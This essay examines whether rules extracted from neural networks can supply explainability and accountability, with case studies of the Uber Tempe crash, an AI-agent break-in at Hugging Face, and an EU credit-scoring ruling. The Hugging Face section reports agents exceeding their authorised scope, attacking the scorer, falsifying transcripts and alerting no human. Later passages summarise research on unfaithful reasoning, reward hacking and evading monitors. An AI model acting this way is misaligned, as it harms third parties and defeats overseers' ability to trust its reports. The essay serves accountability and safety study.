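# Can rules extracted from neural networks meet the demand for explainable and accountable AI in vision and language?

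## The demand for explanations and the proposal to extract rules

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to state, in terms people can understand, why a computer system produced a particular output. It grew alongside deep learning, the technique behind most current systems that recognise images or use language. A deep-learning system contains a neural network, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the outputs are mostly right. It has no list of reasons that someone could look up.

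Neural-symbolic computing (also called neurosymbolic AI) combines such networks, which learn from data, with symbolic logic, which represents knowledge explicitly and supports reasoning with it. Researchers in this area propose extracting the missing reasons from the network itself. Knowledge extraction, or rule extraction, produces a description of what a trained network computes. The description may be a set of rules, a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions), an automaton (a machine that steps between a fixed set of states) or a program.

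The proposal to extract rules from neural networks is older than the deep-learning boom. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces it to the late 1980s, when Gallant wrote a routine that extracted rules from a simple network to explain its inferences. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers that present such methods and reports a burst of work in the 1990s, then a decline and a recent revival. Most of the methods suit shallow networks, which have few layers.

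### Networks and rules

A neural network consists of simple processing units arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for "pedestrian", and the hidden layers lie in between. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds the products and passes the sum through a function that determines how strongly the unit responds. This response, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. During training, a procedure compares the outputs with the right answers and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error, without anyone specifying what each hidden unit should represent.

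The smallest possible case is an invented network of one unit that screens loan applications. It has three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: good income (weight +2), missed payments in the past (weight −3) and an address in District 7 (weight −3). The output is "lend" when the sum exceeds 1. Eight combinations of inputs are possible and only one gets over the line, so the three weights amount to a rule:

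IF good income AND NOT missed payments AND NOT District 7 THEN lend

Each part of the rule is a literal, meaning a basic statement or its negation, and stands for one thing. A reader who objects to the third literal can remove it without changing the others.

Larger networks are rarely so easy to decompose. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) call the representation of knowledge in rules localist, because every concept has its own identifier, and its representation in networks distributed, because a concept corresponds to a vector of continuous values. An image network may have no unit for "wheel". The evidence for a wheel is a pattern of activation across many units, each of which also contributes to other patterns. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager noted in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) that networks with millions of adjustable numbers were already common.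 Nobody can predict what the components of such a network will compute together from the components alone.

### Explainability and accountability

Explainability and accountability are different things, though calls for better AI often mention them together. Explainability is the degree to which someone can state the reasons for a system's output in a form that the person asking can understand. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must justify what a system does and can face consequences for it.

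Explainability and accountability can exist separately. Suppose an anonymous hobbyist posts a ten-line decision tree for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and someone is poisoned by a death cap that the tree classified as edible. Anyone can see which question led to the error, but nobody can be held accountable for the poisoning. Or suppose a railway company uses an unreadable network to look for cracks in its track, and a train derails on a cracked rail that the network had classified as sound. Nobody can explain why the network missed the crack, but the company must still defend its choice of system to the regulator, perhaps with test records, and pay if the defence fails.

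Ras and colleagues define accountability as the extent to which one can attribute responsibility for an outcome to legally or morally relevant agents, and they describe transparency as "normally" a precondition for it. The qualifier is needed because the railway company is accountable for the derailment whether or not the network can be explained. An explanation would help divide the blame, for example between the company and the firm that trained the network.

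The kind of explanation needed also depends on who is asking. In the same authors' example of a self-driving car, the engineer who built the object detector wants to find and repair faults, and so needs a global explanation, which covers how the system behaves in general. The car's buyer, a pedestrian it filmed and the insurer are more likely to ask about a single outcome, which calls for a local explanation.

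Even a person who is formally accountable may have little power over the result. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe experts who sign off on recommendations based on far more data than they could examine. The system sorts that data and shows them only part of it. These experts can become answerable for decisions they feel less and less able to override. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb think rule extraction would help because it would let the expert question the system.

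### The claim and its premises

d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, tied both demands to rules. The impact of deep learning in vision and language, they wrote, together with the growing complexity of autonomous systems, calls for better explainability and accountability. Neural-symbolic systems can help to supply them, because knowledge extraction can turn a network's behaviour into "a set of human-readable expressions". Their paper surveys methods and does not set this out step by step. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

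1. Rules can state the behaviour of a trained network.
2. The rules that an extraction method produces are faithful: they give the outputs that the network gives.
3. The people who need an explanation can read the rules and understand them.
4. Being able to read the rules gives those people what they were asking for, including a basis for holding somebody to account where that was the request.

If all four premises hold for a system, extracted rules meet the demand for that system. The survey makes the weaker claim of contributing to explainable and accountable AI, which a method could do by working for only part of a system or for only some of the people asking. Strength in one premise cannot make up for failure in another. Rules do not explain a network if nobody can read them, however faithful they are, or if they depart from the network, however short and clear they are. The fourth premise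 gets the least support in the survey, which has a section on explainability but none on accountability.

In a later survey, *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) sorted 191 neuro-symbolic studies by whether a person can read the representation that passes between the network and the logic, and whether a person can follow how the system reaches its decisions. They put 74 studies in the lowest class, 110 in the next and seven higher, and judged the gains in explainability "less evident than imagined". The survey covers neuro-symbolic systems of every kind, so it does not test rule extraction specifically, but it does count against the assumption that adding logic to a network makes the whole system readable.

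### The neurosymbolic cycle

Rule extraction is one half of a larger programme, which d'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare to a compiler and a decompiler. The compiler translates known rules into a network, either by setting the network's initial weights or by adding a penalty to its training objective. The decompiler translates a trained network back into rules. Alternating between the two forms the neurosymbolic cycle: extracting rules from the network, reasoning about them, putting the resulting knowledge back and training again. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) wants developers to start the cycle while the network is still only partly trained, and to scale AI up by repeating the cycle instead of enlarging the network.

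An example in the 2019 survey is small enough to show what the reasoning step is for. It consists of three rules, which the early systems KBANN and CILP could each encode in a network:

- A if B and C
- B if C and E and not D
- D if E

A close reader of the rules will notice that the middle one can never apply, because it requires E to be true and D to be false, yet D is true whenever E is. An expert in the subject might conclude that one of the rules is a mistake, correct it and encode the corrected set before the next round of training. Finding the same flaw in the weights would take systematic testing, and the tester would have to suspect the flaw first.

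Only the extraction step is necessary for an explanation. The rest of the cycle offers people a way to change the system if they dislike what the explanation reveals. But d'Avila Garcez himself calls extraction the main bottleneck and, for large language models, a daunting task, "if not impossible".

### Reading the weights or querying the network

Decompositional extraction methods use the network's weights or the activations of its units. For each hidden and output unit, they search for combinations of inputs that are enough to switch the unit on, and write them as rules. They then join the rules of successive layers to connect the network's inputs to its outputs. Some use a more compact form, the M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of its N conditions are true.

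The loan rule above was a decompositional extraction done by hand, which was easy because three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight combinations. Thirty inputs allow more than a billion, and a photograph has far more than thirty pixels. Researchers have found ways to narrow the search, but d'Avila Garcez and colleagues concede that these combinatorial methods do not scale to current networks. They also report that in deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network, extraction from the first layer was fast and effective, but extraction from higher layers lost accuracy. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that decompositional methods assume each unit's activation takes one of a few separate values after training, but in many networks it varies continuously.

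Pedagogical extraction uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of model. TREPAN, the algorithm that Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queries a network and grows a decision tree from the answers. The tree is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network and serves to explain it. However, the tree can reflect only the behavior that the queries revealed. If nobody queries the loan network about an applicant from District 7, the natural result is the rule "IF good income AND NOT missed payments THEN lend", and every answer received will agree with it. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches by using knowledge of the network's internals to guide a rule-learning algorithm.

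Better engineering is unlikely to eliminate long running times altogether. Zhou cites a proof that extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases, which means that the worst-case running time of every known exact method grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

### Four criteria and ten loan applications

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some capability for explanation. They also introduced the four criteria that the field uses to judge extracted rules. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the rules give the correct output. Fidelity is the share for which they give the same output as the network. Consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples the same way.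 Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the rules, and researchers usually approximate it by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

Zhou puts accuracy and fidelity into formulas. With R(x) for the output of the rules on an input x, N(x) for the output of the network and h(x) for the right answer, they come to this:

- fidelity = 1 − Prob(R(x) ≠ N(x))
- accuracy = 1 − Prob(R(x) ≠ h(x))

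The two differ because networks make mistakes. Suppose the loan network has processed ten applications, and "lend" was the right decision whenever the applicant would have repaid. Rule A comes from the network's weights, and Rule B comes from queries that left out District 7. Rule C keeps the condition about the district but omits the one about missed payments.

| Applications | Right decision | Network | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
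|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4: good income, no missed payments | lend | lend | lend | lend | lend |
| 5–6: low income | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 7–8: good income, missed payments | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | lend |
| 9–10: good income, no missed payments, District 7 | lend | refuse | refuse | lend | refuse |
| Fidelity | | | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Accuracy | | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

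Rule B makes better decisions than the network, but it is a badly misleading account of the network. The lender might in good faith give it to a rejected applicant from District 7, who would read that applicants like her get the loan. Rule A repeats both of the network's errors and so reveals them. Rules B and C have the same fidelity, yet B is right ten times and C only six, so neither fidelity nor accuracy can be used as a measure of the other.

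Zhou concluded that researchers had been treating two goals as one: building a readable system that decides well, and understanding a particular network. Someone pursuing the first can treat the network as a tool and ignore fidelity. For the second, they should ignore accuracy, and have no reason to welcome rules that outperform the network. Demands for accountability usually concern a system that has already acted, so they belong with the second goal. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb also treat fidelity as fundamental, and complain that researchers have stopped measuring it for many recent explanation methods. Their main example is LIME, a popular tool that explains single decisions by fitting a simple model around them. Its explanations can have very low fidelity.

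A high fidelity score is not enough either, because the score is an average. If two applications in a thousand came from District 7 and Rule B matched the network on all the others, its fidelity would be 99.8%, but it would still be wrong about the two people with a grievance.

Fidelity also trades off against comprehensibility. The method in *NN2Rules* (2022) can produce a complete list of rules that agrees with the network on every input, so the list is exactly as accurate as the network. A shorter version is easier to read but loses some fidelity and a little accuracy. The first few rules capture most of the fidelity, which helps people who want a general idea of how a system behaves, but is less useful to someone whose case falls under a later rule.

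d'Avila Garcez and Lamb accept that a large rule base may be no easier to understand as a whole than a large network. Their reply is that rules still help with individual cases, since they leave a trace, a record of which conditions led to the outcome. For an applicant from District 7, Rule A leaves a very short one: good income, no missed payments, District 7, refuse. That is a trace through the rules, however, and it explains the network's refusal only if the network turned her down because of her address.

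## How investigators explained a fatal self-driving crash and a break-in by AI agents

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to explain what an autonomous system had done in both cases, and they did not extract rules from a neural network in either. The two cases therefore show what evidence people use after something goes wrong, and whether extracted rules would have added to it.

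### The last six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph along a route that Uber had mapped in advance. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

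The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, using the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, and a goal that the software assigned according to the class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated that object as stationary.

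Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history and started again. The data from the car show how often this happened with Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
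| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
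| 0.02 | | operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. A few successive positions would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane, but the software never kept more than about a second of them. Even when a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would continue along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and doing so once might not have been enough. Away from crosswalks, it assigned pedestrians no goal and could predict a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian while they moved.

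The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no sound alerted her when the delay began.

After the delay, the car's response depended on two limits, a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a maximum rate of 5 metres per second cubed at which deceleration could build up. If braking within those limits would prevent the crash, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reported that the braking system "was not designed to avoid an imminent collision". This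 is slightly too strong, because the design ruled out hard braking only when it came too late to prevent a collision, even if it could still have made the collision less severe. In this crash, it was much too late to prevent the collision. At the permitted rate, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum.

The Volvo had factory-installed emergency braking, but ATG disabled it whenever the test software was driving. The two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

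The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet displaying the car's route just before the crash, but the tablet's log recorded no such interaction. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

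The tablet, the phone and the camera had produced separate records of what the operator was doing, so the investigators did not have to rely on her account. They checked the car in a similar way, by comparing ATG's data with data from Volvo's control modules where the two overlapped.

### Which causes extracted rules could have revealed

The NTSB did not state which parts of the software were written by hand and which came from training, but its descriptions allow a rough division. The goals, the braking limits and the one-second delay look like engineers' choices. Self-driving cars normally use a trained network to classify objects from sensor data.

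Most of the engineers' choices are easy to put as rules:

- IF an object's classification changes THEN discard its earlier positions
- IF an object is "other" THEN treat it as stationary
- IF braking within the limits cannot prevent a collision THEN do not brake hard

ATG's engineers would have learned nothing from extracting these rules if they had written the rules themselves. An outsider could have learned something, but the NTSB got the same information from ATG.

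Each of these rules is readable and could plausibly be defended on its own. The danger came from combining a classifier that kept changing its output with a path predictor that discarded the object's history at each change. To find it, someone would have had to reason about the rules together, as the expert did with rules A, B and D in the earlier example. They would also have needed to test how often the classifications changed on real roads.

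The NTSB never settled why the classifier failed, and rule extraction might have helped here. One passage of the final report attributes the failure to a design that made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks. Another treats it as an example of the general difficulty of identifying objects, and adds that the software could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would jaywalk. These are different faults, and they might produce different rules. If the classifier took account of the distance to a crosswalk, an extracted rule for "pedestrian" might contain the literal "near a crosswalk", which would stand out as much as District 7 did in the loan rule. If the trouble was a poor sensor image of a woman behind a bicycle at night, the rules might show only a muddle of weak conditions. It is a separate question whether extraction from image classifiers is good enough to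 tell these faults apart. The rules would also have to be faithful in unusual scenes like this one, not just on average.

ATG changed its software enough to avoid the crash in simulation, without publishing any such explanation. After the crash, it made the software keep an object's tracking history through reclassifications and account for the possibility that pedestrians might cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, permitted hard braking even when a crash was unavoidable and quadrupled the limit on how fast deceleration could build up. When ATG ran the Tempe scene through a version from September 2018, the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because so many things had changed at once, the simulation cannot show which mattered most.

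The remaining causes were organisational and could not have been identified from rules extracted from a network. In the autumn of 2017, ATG cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. It installed cameras that faced the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The company also knew that people jaywalk, but its software made no allowance for jaywalkers. Its fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times, its operators said they met jaywalkers routinely, and its training used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them.

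### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash but does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. It found that the probable cause of this crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed as contributing factors ATG's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that seldom fails. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

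Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that the NTSB's list of contributing factors omits the driving system itself. That is a fair reading of the formal statement, although the NTSB's separate findings do cover the misclassification and the braking design. The omission matters for accountability because most people will remember the short statement of cause, which begins with the operator looking at her phone.

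A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal charges. In March 2019, the prosecutor in charge of the case found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test, and in May 2018, KQED reported, the company pulled its self-driving cars out of the state and eliminated about 300 jobs.

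This difference has legal reasons, since it is hard to prove a company guilty of a crime, but the evidence was also uneven. The records covered the operator's conduct second by second. The NTSB's report gives ATG's own explanation for the decision to remove the second person from the car, which was that the change let it run more cars and that the tablet had made the work simpler. ATG could not document how often it had checked its operators' videos, because it kept records only when it found an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos before the crash.

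Automatic logging, which the EU's AI Act will require of high-risk systems, can thus make it easier to hold someone to account, but not necessarily the person with the most control. This particular imbalance will be less common once nobody sits behind the wheel. The NTSB has since opened an investigation into a Waymo car that struck a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. Waymo classes the car's system as Level 4, meaning it does not rely on a person to take over within its operating area.

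### What the agents wrote

The Hugging Face break-in left a very different record. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can exploit known software weaknesses. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI published its own report in August 2026. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account of the agents' reasoning, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI but did not see the company's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their brief.

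The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded what a single agent did and its chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers or acts. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. By tracing messages back to the agents that posted them, they could connect what an agent wrote for others with what it wrote in its own reasoning.

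The investigators had AI models label the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one label allowed per transcript. The models labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, the program that would grade the agents' work. They labeled 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 as writing about helping other agents. When the models had to assign each agent one primary motive, they chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

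Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they were looking for another way to get a passing grade. They had inferred from a published paper on the benchmark that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so hundreds of agents were working on a problem that did not exist. The agents stated their false assumption plainly in their chains of thought, but it is hard to see how anyone could have discovered it from a list of network inputs and outputs.

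They also contained evidence that agents had recognised the limits of their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back from particular steps, and one declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but none of them alerted a human.

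### How far the investigators trusted the record

The investigators cautioned that they had not had time to inspect the motive labels in detail, and they thought the categories for the primary motive were often ambiguous. By tracing a random sample of messages, they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Some of the agents had also tampered with the evidence. Because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts, they had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command or result from the real one. Wijk and colleagues found such falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. They thought large-scale deception unlikely, since they would have expected to find intermediate cases too, but successful enough tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. By contrast, investigators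 of the Tempe crash had no reason to suspect the car's software of falsifying its records, and they could compare those records with those from a second manufacturer's equipment.

The transcripts were also far too long for the investigators to read in full, often running to millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so they delegated most of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a graph. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description, and the analysis did not explicitly call this deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the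 model had misled them on purpose, though they noticed no case of it.

### Whether a chain of thought gives the real reasons

Even an authentic, complete transcript might not show what caused the agent's behaviour. The operator in Tempe gave a reason for looking down that the records contradicted, and a language model's explanation of its own behaviour can also be wrong. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it includes the factors that determined the output.

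Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured that answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. They also trained a model on tasks with a loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The model learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in five of six settings it mentioned the loophole in fewer than 2% of cases.

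These results count less against using chains of thought as evidence than they seem to, because hints are a special case. A model can act on a hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) separates reasoning that merely rationalises an answer from reasoning that the model needs in order to reach it. On tasks hard enough to require written steps, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read those steps.

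The attack on Hugging Face took days of planning and coordination, so it resembles these harder tasks, and the chains of thought are probably good evidence of what the agents were trying to do. Their conduct also supports the finding about motive, since agents on the board had spent most of the two days before the attack working on ways to fool the evaluation. The more sympathetic motives are less certain. An agent that wrote about helping its peers might have acted the same way without that sentence. Testing this would require running the agent again under altered conditions, which nobody outside OpenAI could do because the company had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either.

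Extracted rules have an advantage over a chain of thought here, because anyone who can query the network can measure the rules' fidelity, and a chain of thought has no such score. But the lack of access that prevented a rerun would also have prevented pedagogical extraction, which requires querying the network. Someone could instead try to fit a rule to the transcripts, perhaps "IF the task is impossible AND other agents are cheating THEN join them". The agent that refused would be a counterexample, and without further queries it would be hard to tell which condition was missing.

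Chains of thought may also become less useful as evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training for writing that it intended to cheat. Under strong enough pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A developer who responds to incidents by training such thoughts away could therefore destroy evidence that later investigators will need. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. After a comparable incident with that model, a motive study like the one in August might yield less evidence.

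### Who set the terms

METR had proposed a broader inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should also ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI left out both questions, along with the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. Wijk and colleagues could therefore explain what the agents were after when they attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it, or who at the company should have prevented it.

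OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, and it limited verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought to thirty. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, except where noted, the report omitted nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by those conclusions but acknowledged that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by the concern that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", required by law if necessary.

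The NTSB also depended on the company, since Uber's ATG supplied the dataset and played back the sensor data. But the agency had its mandate from Congress, Uber did not choose its questions, and it published findings about the company's management as well as its software. OpenAI's investigators had a written record of the system's reasoning, which the NTSB lacked, but they had much less freedom to ask who should be held accountable for what the system did.

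## What the law requires: a refused phone contract in Austria

In the European Union, a person affected by certain automated decisions can demand an explanation herself, without waiting for an investigation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that explanation must contain.

### The score and the dispute

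An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

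D&B objected that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had. It had told CK her score and explained that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this information did not let her understand how the score had been produced. The decision was final, but the City of Vienna refused CK's request to enforce it because it considered that D&B had done its duty, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK challenged the refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to decide exactly what D&B must disclose.

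That court appointed an expert, who said D&B should disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert said D&B should also provide a list of the scores it had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers.

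A check was warranted because the score D&B had sent to CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation she received was short and easy to follow, but it seems to have explained a result that the operator never acted on.

Nothing in the judgment suggests that D&B used a neural network, and a formula with equal weights would be simple. The obstacle was secrecy, so nobody in this case needed rule extraction. But the same article applies to a company that scores people with a network, so the court's standard is a fair test for extracted rules.

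D&B owed CK the explanation even though it was the phone operator that had refused her the contract. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU court held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when concluding or ending a contract. Without that ruling, CK might have had to ask the operator for an explanation, and the operator may have known little more than the score.

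### What counts as an explanation

The word for "meaningful" differs between language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful" and the Romanian one a word for "relevant", while the English and German words can mean either intelligible or of some value. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both understandable and useful to the person who receives it.

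The court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach a given result. The company must present this explanation in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. When such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, she can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. An explanation is meant to help her use these rights, since she can do little with them if she does not know why the decision went against her.

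Neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets the standard, because they are not concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been sufficient by itself. But a company cannot escape the duty by claiming that its system is too complex to explain.

For profiling like D&B's, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find a simpler explanation sufficient, in which D&B tells CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which change to the input would have changed the decision. The CJEU offered it as one acceptable form among others.

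An extracted rule could fail this standard in several ways. If it disagrees with the network in the applicant's case, it does not state the principles actually applied, however high its average fidelity. A complete list of several hundred rules would probably fail for the same reason as the formula, so a company would have to pick the rule that covers the applicant. Even a short, faithful rule is of little use if it mentions only an internal variable that she cannot dispute.

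The court also dealt with CK's two conflicting results. If the Vienna court finds that the real assessment differed from the one D&B sent her, D&B must explain how it reached the real one.

### Who can check the explanation

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify what she is told, because otherwise a company could send her anything. The CJEU mainly addressed her personal data, whose accuracy she can check under the general right of access. It did not expressly give her a right to test the explanation against the scoring system.

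An authority or a court is better placed to do that. A company that believes the requested information contains trade secrets or other people's data must submit it to the data protection authority or the competent court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Because the result depends on the individual case, the CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. It also repeated that the weighing should not leave the person with no information at all.

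This procedure is meant to decide on disclosure, but an authority that has the formula or the network could also run the applicant's data through it and compare the result with the explanation. Rule extraction might make disputes over disclosure less common. One rule about one applicant reveals much less about a scoring system than the formula and its table of values, so a company has less reason to keep the rule secret.

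### The AI Act's duties and their dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. People can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The right applies when a decision is based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

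Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can also apply when a clerk refuses a contract based on a score. Rules extracted from a network would supply only part of the explanation the deployer must provide. They might show why the score was low, but the score's role in the decision depends on the people who used it, for example on whether the clerk was free to ignore it.

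An amendment called the Digital Omnibus changed several of the Act's dates shortly before they arrived. Another law firm, White & Case, reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed part, Chapter III, includes Article 12 on logs and Article 13 on transparency.

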